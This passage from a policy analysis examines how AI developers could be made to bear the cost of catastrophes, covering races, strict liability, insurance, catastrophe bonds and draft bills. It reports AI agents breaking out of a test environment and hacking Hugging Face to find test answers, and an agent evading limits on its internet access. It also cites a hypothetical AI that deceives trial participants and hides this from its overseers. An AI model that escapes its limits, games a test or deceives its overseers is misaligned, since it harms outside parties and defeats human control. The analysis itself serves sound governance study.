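Bessent added that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". They are legally free to do so, but in Gan's model, if one of three developers slowed alone to the pace of a common rule, it would achieve only about a quarter of the rule's reduction in risk and would probably lose the race. Bessent's remark is a reasonable reply to a developer that wants to shift its losses onto others, but not to one that would slow down if its rivals did.

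### Who paid for the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for answers to a test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

Some of the burden fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision to run the test but had to deal with the intrusion. OpenAI had to investigate and delay some of its work. It is unclear whether OpenAI compensated Hugging Face. Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the breach, but this was a political judgement rather than a court's.

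Other developers may also have suffered. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. American reactor owners were in a similar position after Three Mile Island. This shared risk gives each developer a reason to care about the others' safety, but can also tempt it to keep quiet about its own incidents.

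OpenAI could almost certainly have paid for any damage to Hugging Face, so inability to pay can't explain the breach. Investors valued the company at around $852 billion in the last reported deal before the breach, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. OpenAI might still have taken too little care if it expected victims not to sue or courts not to hold it responsible. A simpler explanation is that it overestimated how well it had contained its agents. It had little to gain from letting the breach happen, and the breach exposed it to investigations and embarrassment.

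On 9 October, after Anthropic had disclosed a breach of its own, the White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not specify the consequences of failing to comply. Prompt reporting gives insurers and courts some of the direct evidence of care that Holmström's theory calls for. But a developer has a reason to look less hard for problems if it expects to be punished for those it reports and thinks unreported ones are unlikely to be discovered.

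### Developers that paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some delay after these incidents. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

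In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause other training and evaluation in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That report traces the decision to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

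These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, which is that no leading developer ever slows down alone. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model on 22 September, so OpenAI was giving an active competitor an advantage.

They are weaker evidence that OpenAI was protecting strangers. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and customers it harmed could sue or leave. Shavell's theory predicts that even a selfish firm will try to avoid harming its customers. OpenAI might also have feared new regulation, since Congress and the White House were already paying attention.

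The pauses may have set developers back less than they appear to have. In Gan's race, a developer would accept a two-week delay only if it cut the cumulative hazard by about four percentage points. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, and researchers could carry on with other work, so it probably delayed the company by less than two weeks. A gain in safety much smaller than four points could therefore have made it worthwhile.

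Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said in September that safety concerns made it a bad time to list the company's shares. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready to list before 2027.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised never to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a pause only if it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Independent evaluators noted that these conditions would be much harder to meet.

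The policy would therefore not require a developer in second place to stop, however dangerous its next model seemed. Anthropic may think that a pause by a trailing developer would do little for safety, since the leader would carry on. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Because the new policy mentions rivals, competition explains the change better than moral hazard does. A company that only wanted to leave its losses to others would have no reason to stop when it was ahead. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, similarly argues that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie, but that the promise had become a competitive disadvantage. However, a developer can nearly always claim that its lead is too small, so a promise to stop only when ahead would also suit a company that never meant to pause.

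Anthropic had loosened a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, with warning signs to look for, before training a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having done all of this, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic also said it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level, though Obsolete found the definition less detailed than originally promised.

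On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's registration statement presents a slower pace as something for the whole industry and does not commit the company to slowing alone. He also thinks its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI. But on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business or political pressure. Amodei did not say whether that promise would hold if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic, the case the February change addressed.

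### Telling the explanations apart

At least five explanations could account for a developer that warns of disaster but continues development anyway. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a useful way to choose among them. It asks readers how likely the same evidence would be if Anthropic's leaders were sincere, and how likely it would be if they cared more about winning. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases gives no reason to favor either explanation.

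| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | The developer neglects precautions that protect strangers but takes equally costly ones that protect itself | It takes similar care over both |
| A race | It slows down once a common rule binds its rivals | It keeps up its speed under such a rule, or tries to block one |
| Honest error | It takes more care as soon as it discovers a danger, before anyone threatens a penalty | It learns of a danger and changes nothing |
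| Marketing | It stresses the danger to customers but ignores it in private decisions | It gives up large sales because of the danger |
| A bid for protective regulation | It backs rules that cost smaller rivals more than itself | It backs rules that would cost it the most |

Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerously good they are. Anthropic does stress safety to attract business customers. But the legal reasons for disclosure explain better than marketing does why the company warned investors that it might face large uninsured losses. Marketing also doesn't explain why a developer would shelve a finished model, unless the publicity was worth more than the lost sales.

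Rivals and White House officials think that Anthropic uses safety warnings to slow its competitors, according to Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?*. Bessent made a related complaint about the large labs when he warned Congress against "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company can believe its warnings and still prefer rules that suit it, so one would need to compare how a proposed rule would affect each developer. A rule that slowed the largest training runs would mainly affect the leaders, while one that required expensive paperwork from everyone would burden newcomers most.

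Honest error is a plausible explanation for the breach of Hugging Face and the first pauses. It is less plausible where people inside a company already think the danger is large. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI could kill humanity within a decade at around 10%, although reports differ on whether he meant more than 10% or at most 10%. He does not speak for management, but leaders who hear such estimates from their own staff and go ahead need some further reason, such as a belief that the world is safer with their company at the frontier than without it.

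The record gives the most direct support to competition between developers as a reason for taking risks, because Anthropic made its rivals' position a factor in its own policy. Moral hazard is harder to establish. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill suggests that it cares about liability, but not that it has taken a risk it would have refused if it had to pay for all the resulting harm.

Court cases might produce better evidence. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. If a court orders the release of the developers' internal documents, these might show whether executives discussed who would pay for a disaster when they decided how much testing to do.

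A comparison within a single company would be even more informative. Some precautions mainly protect the developer, such as preventing outages that would drive away customers. Others mainly protect strangers, such as checking whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. A race discourages any precaution that causes delay, whomever it protects. So if a developer regularly accepted a week's delay to prevent a $100 million loss of its own, but not to prevent an equally likely loss of the same size to strangers, the race could not explain the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Those evaluators would be well placed to make this comparison if the companies let them see how managers decide which tests are worth a delay.

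## Proposals to make developers bear more of the loss

A developer can escape the loss from a disaster if it can't pay, the law caps what it owes, an insurer pays without monitoring it, or the state covers the loss. Even when the company bears the loss, the people who made the decision may not. Lawyers and insurance researchers have proposed several remedies. Nobody has tested whether any of them would make AI developers more careful, so the case for each rests on reasoning and on precedents from other industries.

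### Paying without proof of fault

If an AI model injures a stranger in the United States, its developer usually has to pay only if the developer was negligent. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it was not negligent. American law already applies strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

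Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to extend strict liability to frontier AI. His best argument is that it would give developers a reason to invent new safety measures. Courts judge negligence by comparing a developer's conduct with established practice, so a developer that already follows it gains little by looking for something better. Under strict liability, any discovery that prevented accidents would save the developer money. This matters more for AI than for most industries because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

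Strict liability would let victims hold a developer liable without proving that it did anything wrong, which they may be unable to do, but it does not close any of the five routes. It would probably also need new legislation. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they rarely apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control.

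The main objection is that strict liability could stop useful innovation. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that Covid vaccines and rocket launches have liability waivers, and that software companies mostly avoid liability through contracts in which customers accept the product as is. He fears that lawsuits could halt the growth of software.

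Suppose that releasing an AI model would earn its developer $2 billion, bring customers and the public another $10 billion in benefits, and cause $3 billion of expected harm even with reasonable care. Society would gain $9 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under a negligence rule, it would keep its $2 billion if it took reasonable care, so it would go ahead. In an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan favours negligence for AI partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders.

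But if the expected harm were $15 billion, society would lose $3 billion from the release, and a careful developer would still profit from it under the negligence rule. Weil proposes making developers pay for harm and rewarding outside benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the first case, any subsidy above $1 billion would be enough to make the release profitable. This is a good solution if governments can tell which models will benefit outsiders, but that may be as hard as measuring the danger.

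Ball himself doubts that AI can or should keep the protection that software has. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that volunteer for oversight. In exchange, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under the terms described in *Liability for misuse of models*, a developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifying body could withdraw it if the developer broke the rules. One version would limit full protection to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. For larger harms, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

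Ball's plan would excuse developers from some losses in return for inspections. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers with such protection have less reason to do more than the standards require, which could freeze safety practice at an early stage.

### Damages for a disaster that almost happened

Liability rules cannot make a bankrupt developer pay for a catastrophe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, at a time when the developer could still pay them.

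In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion, so the court awards each participant another $20 million, or $2 billion in total.

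That sum would be enough only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the chance of it was 1 in 20, the developer would have expected to pay just $100 million for a $2 billion risk. To make the developer count the whole risk in advance, the court would have to divide the expected loss by the chance of the smaller accident:

damages = $2 billion ÷ (1/20) = $40 billion.

The table repeats the sum for other chances and for a firm that can pay at most $100 billion.

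| Chance of the smaller accident | Damages needed | What the firm could pay | Share of the $2 billion risk it would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $40 billion | $40 billion | All |
| 1 in 50 | $100 billion | $100 billion | All |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $100 billion | Half |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 billion | $100 billion | A twentieth |

Weil's proposal therefore reduces the problem of firms being unable to pay, but, as he acknowledges, only for dangers that are fairly likely to give a warning first. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous harm would give no warning, and the firm would never face the punitive damages.

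The rule could also encourage developers to suppress the warnings. A developer that cut the chance of the smaller accident from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, without making the catastrophe any less likely, would save $1 billion on average if the damages stayed at $40 billion. A court could remove this gain by raising the damages to $80 billion, but only if it knew about the change. Weil accepts that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect this.

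American courts would not currently award such sums. They usually require proof of malice or recklessness before adding punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the ordinary damages. In Weil's example the multiple is 200, and with damages of $40 billion it would be 4,000. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. The objection to high multiples may be harder to remove, because it rests partly on the constitutional right to due process.

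A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the $40 billion would fall to $4 billion. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has at least seen how the system failed.

His article replied to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had argued three months earlier that lawsuits should mainly "fill the gap" until proper regulation exists. They point out that victims may never learn that an AI model was involved, for example when someone steals their bank password. Cases can take years or decades, and most end in a settlement that sets no precedent. Liability also does little to restrain developers that wrongly believe their models are safe, and those developers may be the most eager to release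 them.

Weil would have legislatures address delay and overconfidence by setting the rules in advance and requiring more insurance for more dangerous models. So both sides want new laws, and they disagree mainly about whether to rely more on lawsuits or on regulators.

Neither approach to liability would cover some of the harm caused by a race between developers. Suppose Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushed and caused a disaster. Weil thinks it would not be plausible to hold Meta liable.

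### Compulsory insurance under a cap

Compulsory insurance could partly close two of the routes. An insurer would pay what the developer couldn't, and could charge more or refuse cover if the developer was careless. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version based on nuclear insurance. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would have to insure against this liability, which would have a cap. It would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer. Insurers could then put all their available money behind one policy, instead of also covering the developer's suppliers and customers for the same disaster.

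The best objection is that a cap on liability lets developers avoid some of the loss, which the insurance is meant to prevent. Trout replies that developers already avoid any loss beyond what they can pay. If the cap is well above that amount, and they must insure up to it, more money is at stake than before. He argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap. He also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would just scale back their work.

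Anthropic now has $237 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $200 billion cap would reduce what it could have to pay. Trout's claim about care is also a judgement unsupported by data. The firm in the earlier example would take its $3 billion precaution only if it had at least $600 billion at stake.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's later study, sets out when insurance should make developers more careful rather than less. The insurer must have an existing cause of carelessness to correct, such as inability to pay, hope of a rescue or overconfident founders. It must also prevent more harm than its cover encourages. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers already press companies to make safe products.

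For AI, Trout recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would provide the cover. Competing insurers may charge too little in order to win customers, and each may be unwilling to pay for safety research that the others could use. He would also ban pure captives, because a developer that insured itself through one would in effect be inspecting itself.

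Insurers might not have enough money or knowledge to do this. Munich Re's limit is $50 million, so a law that required $200 billion of cover today would amount to a ban. Weil accepts that under his own insurance requirement, a developer that can't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to provide enough capital instead, would not be allowed to deploy its model.

Trout replies that insurers of rare disasters learn about the risk by working out how an accident could happen and sending specialists to inspect, as nuclear insurers do, rather than by relying on past claims. This is only partly reassuring, because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

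*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes backing private insurance with public money. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would insure the insurers against the most extreme losses. This would replace a possible government rescue with a guaranteed one. It could still be an improvement if the government charged each developer according to its risk, because developers now pay nothing for the chance of a rescue. A flat fee would repeat the mistake of Michigan's fund for leaking fuel tanks.

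Weil rejects the nuclear model altogether. He argues that capping liability and having the public cover losses above the cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent catastrophes, he thinks developers or their insurers should bear even the most extreme losses.

### Making rivals pay for one another

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

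Trout, Dattani and Kvist all have a commercial interest in the idea. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout is a research fellow. As they explain in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the company develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risks. Compulsory insurance would therefore bring it business. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he finished his longer study before joining AIUC and that the company did not pay for it.

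A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than the American nuclear pool. If five developers shared losses equally, one that caused a $50 billion loss would bear $10 billion of it, or 20%. In the nuclear pool, a company with one reactor bears about 1% of the payments. Each AI developer would therefore have more reason to be careful and to check that the others were.

A mutual of five companies can't spread a loss very widely, and an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of all five just when they had to pay. The companies would also have to let inspectors see their secrets, which was one reason oil companies resisted a similar body. The mutual would reduce that problem if it employed its own inspectors rather than borrowing them from rival companies.

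Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, whether or not they had formed a mutual. Developers that seemed riskier, judging by measures such as computing power and AI revenue, would owe more.

Consider again the firm with $100 billion that has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage and could halve this chance for $3 billion. Suppose its four rivals were also liable for the damage, and each could pay $200 billion. Victims could then collect $900 billion instead of $100 billion. The precaution would still save the firm only $0.5 billion in expected payments, but it would save its rivals $4 billion together. They could give the firm the other $2.5 billion it needs to cover the precaution and still save money overall.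 Each rival alone would save only $1 billion, so they would have to act together.

Friedman expects developers to reach agreements of this kind, for example to share safety tools or submit to outside audits. He suggests explicitly exempting these agreements from competition law so that developers can make them without fear of prosecution.

A developer might take less care if it knew its rivals would pay, so Friedman says they should pay only after it has run out of money. The developer would then lose as much as it does now, and the cost of its remaining carelessness would fall on its rivals, which can put pressure on it, rather than on the public. However, he would consider exceptions for a failing developer that seemed especially valuable, perhaps because it was close to a breakthrough in safety. Every large developer would claim to be that valuable, so the exceptions could lead developers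 to hope for a rescue again.

Shared liability might also give the leading developers a reason to keep newcomers out. A small company with little to lose could cause a disaster that bankrupted them all, and they could cite that risk to present any barrier to entry as a safety measure.

### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond raises money for victims before a disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) applies the idea to AI.

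A developer would set up a separate company, which would sell the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly "coupon", like an insurance premium. If a disaster met the conditions set out in the bond, the separate company would pay the money out and the investors would lose it. This partly solves the problem of developers being unable to pay, because the money is already set aside and the developer can't spend it on anything else.

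It would be difficult to make the bonds large enough to cover a catastrophe. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and, because the risk is new and uncertain, would want a further four to six times that, for a total coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a bond of $350 million to $500 million. A $1 trillion disaster would cost at least 2,000 times as much. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. A $100 billion bond would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year, or 15% to 21% of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

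To encourage care, each developer's coupon would depend on an independent index of its safety practices. At the starting size, this would matter very little. If better practices cut a developer's coupon from 14% to 10% on a $100 million bond, the developer would save $4 million a year, which is about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

The bond also needs a clear definition of the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but the event might not coincide with real harm. Basing payment on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about who was responsible, but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

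Investors might stay away because an AI disaster would probably hit their technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil reply that a failure to sell would be informative, because it might mean the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But it might only mean that investors did not trust the definition of a disaster.

### Rules for losses that nobody could collect

All these payments become ineffective when a disaster is large enough. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. If a disaster killed most people or destroyed the legal system, nobody could collect anything.

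Charging a premium in advance does not fully solve this problem. An insurer charges only for claims it expects to pay, so it would charge nothing for the risk of human extinction. A government could tax the risk instead, but Weil thinks this would be difficult because outsiders can't easily tell how much risk a decision adds. A regulator that could measure the risk well enough to tax it could also order developers to take precautions.

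A serious weakness of rules made in advance is that regulators have to guess how a system will fail, while a court ruling after an accident knows how it did. Developers that expect to pay for harm can also look for the cheapest way to prevent it, whereas a rule may require something expensive and useless. Weil adds that no regulator could write rules that would make very capable AI safe, short of a global ban above some level of capability. But a regulator that doesn't know how to make a model safe can still require good evidence of its safety before a developer deploys it.

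Liability and safety rules work well together for losses that a developer or its insurer can pay, but society has to rely on the rules alone for losses that nobody could pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so the threat of a lawsuit helps enforce the rule. Liability can also encourage developers to do more than the rules require.

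Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists Illinois, California and New York among the states that have enacted safeguards. An audit doesn't make a developer pay for any loss, but it gives insurers and courts direct evidence of how careful the developer has been, which they otherwise lack.

However, auditors may have little reason to be strict. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to independent verification organisations, which would check AI models but lose no money if they approved a dangerous one. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they want accurate safety ratings and fund an institute to produce them. Requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance would give their insurers a similar interest in accurate audits, at least for losses the insurers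 could pay.

The EU AI Act relies more on fines. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $68 billion, the limit would be about $2 billion. A developer can afford such a fine, and the Commission doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt to impose it. But the fine alone would not persuade a purely selfish developer to take a precaution that cost $3 billion, even if the developer was certain to be caught. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the lost sales could cost the developer far more than the fine.

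Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public on 16 October 2026, would let a court stop a dangerous model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

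Independent evaluators would assess each developer and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill would also override state rules on outside audits, possibly including those in Illinois.

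The word "imminent" could matter more than the $1 billion figure. A model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage sometime in the next few years has an expected cost of $100 billion, but a judge might not find the danger imminent. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said on 20 October that it would revise the bill.

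Anthropic also has an interest in who can suspend a model. In June, export controls forced it to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, which the draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies might have prevented. There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, since officials could otherwise use safety as an excuse to punish a company they disliked. But a model that had escaped its developer's control might do most of its damage before the hearing.

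Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that a group of senators has drafted a third bill. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported in October that the competing proposals were unlikely to advance in the near term.

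### What each proposal leaves open

None of these proposals deals directly with executives who may have left before the damage appears. Premiums and bond coupons help a little, because they reduce this year's profits and perhaps this year's bonuses. Holding back part of executives' pay for several years, as bank regulators in some countries require, would be more direct.

The proposals also do little about states that develop dangerous AI themselves. Weil notes that liability, like most forms of regulation, starts to break down if a government nationalises AI development.

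In the table, "open" means that a proposal does little or nothing about that way of escaping loss. Unlike the other proposals, rules made in advance leave the developer's share of the loss unchanged, but they can require care from a developer that would never pay for the loss.

| Proposal | Inability to pay | Liability cap | Insurer that does not monitor | Rescue by the state | Decision-makers who escape the loss |
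|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Punitive damages for near-disasters | Reduced if warnings are likely | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Reduced up to the cap | Made worse if the cap is below what the developer could pay | Closed if the insurer inspects and prices by risk | Open above the cap | Slightly reduced by yearly premiums |
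| Mutual insurer | Reduced up to what members can pay | Open | Reduced if members check one another | Open | Slightly reduced by yearly premiums |
| Shared liability among rivals | Victims collect more, but the developer's own loss is the same | Open | Open | Reduced, unless failing developers get exceptions | Open |
| Catastrophe bonds | Reduced up to the size of the bond | Open | Reduced if the coupon depends on safety | Open | Slightly reduced by yearly coupons |
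| Federal reinsurance | Reduced up to the government's limit | Open | Depends on the private insurer | Made certain, but the government can charge for it | Open |
| Audits, fines and stop orders | Open, but care no longer depends on it | Open, but care no longer depends on it | Reduced if insurers use the audits | Open | Open unless executives face penalties |

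## How to reason about competing, coordinating or abstaining

Some AI developers believe that their technology could cause a disaster and build it anyway. They argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would build it instead. This can be a good reason to compete, but it depends on estimates that the developer has an incentive to bias.

### Replacing a less careful rival

Suppose a rival is going to build an AI system that has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it leads the field. A second developer would run only a 10% risk if it led, and it has an even chance of leading if it enters the race. If the second developer stays out, the risk is 15%. If it enters, the risk is the average of the two, 12.5%.

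A new competitor can also make the race itself more dangerous, because everyone has less time for safety work. If this adds k percentage points to the risk, whoever leads, the risk after entry is

½(10 + k) + ½(15 + k) = 12.5 + k.

Entering therefore lowers the risk only if k is below 2.5. In general, k must be below

q(R − U),

where q is the developer's chance of leading, R is the risk if the rival leads and U is the risk if the developer leads. The table shows how quickly this limit falls if the developer has been too optimistic.

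| Developer's own risk | Its chance of leading | Entry lowers the total risk only if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 13% | 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 25% | 1.25 points |
| 13% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 15% | Any | 0 |

Assuming that k is small would be unwise. In Gan's main case, adding a third developer to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 53% to 75%, so k would be 22. That model assumes a very dangerous technology and equally careful developers, so the figure does not apply directly to this example.

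The calculation also assumes that the rival will build the system whatever happens. If there were a 20% chance that nobody would build it without the second developer, perhaps because investors or the government lost interest, staying out would leave a risk of 12%. Entering would then raise the risk even if k were zero, and the developer could no longer claim to be making the world safer by entering. This would not settle whether it should stay out, because the public would lose the system's benefits if nobody built it.

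### Why a developer should distrust its own figures

A developer can easily underestimate its own risk. It knows its own precautions in detail but learns about its rivals' mainly from their accidents and publications. It is also likely to be more optimistic than most people who considered the same venture. If ten groups make honest but imprecise estimates of the risk of building AI themselves, the groups with the lowest estimates are the most likely to go ahead, and those estimates will tend to be too low.

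The rival may be making the same calculation, estimating its own risk at 10% and the other developer's at 15%. They can't both be right. If the true figure is 12.5% for both, any positive k makes entry harmful.

It is even easier to underestimate k, because most of it comes from other people's reactions. Rivals may cut their testing short, investors may put more money into the field, and employees may leave to start their own companies. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each new company may have been more careful than the ones before it, but OpenAI's founders could hardly have accounted for these two future competitors in any estimate of k.

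Moral hazard makes these errors worse. A developer that enters keeps the profits but bears only a small part of any added risk, so it loses little by underestimating k. It could partly correct for this by asking people with no stake in the decision to estimate both numbers, and by publishing in advance the figures at which it would withdraw.

Frightening estimates from a company that wants new rules deserve the same suspicion. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that Amodei does not explain his forecast that a swarm of AI agents will be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months.

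### The case for competing

The calculation so far leaves out any good a careful developer does without winning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that Anthropic's existence can lower the risk from the whole industry, because rivals copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which fits his account.

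Suppose the rival follows a careful developer's example and cuts its own risk from 15% to 11%. The total risk after entry becomes 10.5% plus k, so entry helps if k is below 4.5 percentage points. Even if the developer had only a one-in-ten chance of leading, the limit would be 4.1 points. Most of the benefit then comes from influencing the rival rather than from winning, and a developer that stayed slightly behind might add less to k.

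Amodei accepts part of this. He says a company that is behind can still influence others, though less strongly, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. If even the best practices in the industry are inadequate, as he thinks they are, the improvement is not worth the added racing.

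Safety researchers may also need access to advanced models. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now worry about. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. This is a strong argument for having careful people at the frontier, but a weaker one for pushing it forward, because researchers could spend years on the models that already exist. Outsiders could also do some of the work if companies gave them enough access.

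The case for competing is strongest when the rival is hostile. If a government would use advanced AI to threaten or dominate other countries, its success would be bad even if the technology never malfunctioned. If the second developer considers such a rival's victory as bad as another 10 percentage points of disaster risk, it should be willing to enter as long as k is below 7.5. But the rival can reason the same way about the second developer, and their mutual fear makes both willing to accept a more dangerous race.

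### The unilateralist's curse

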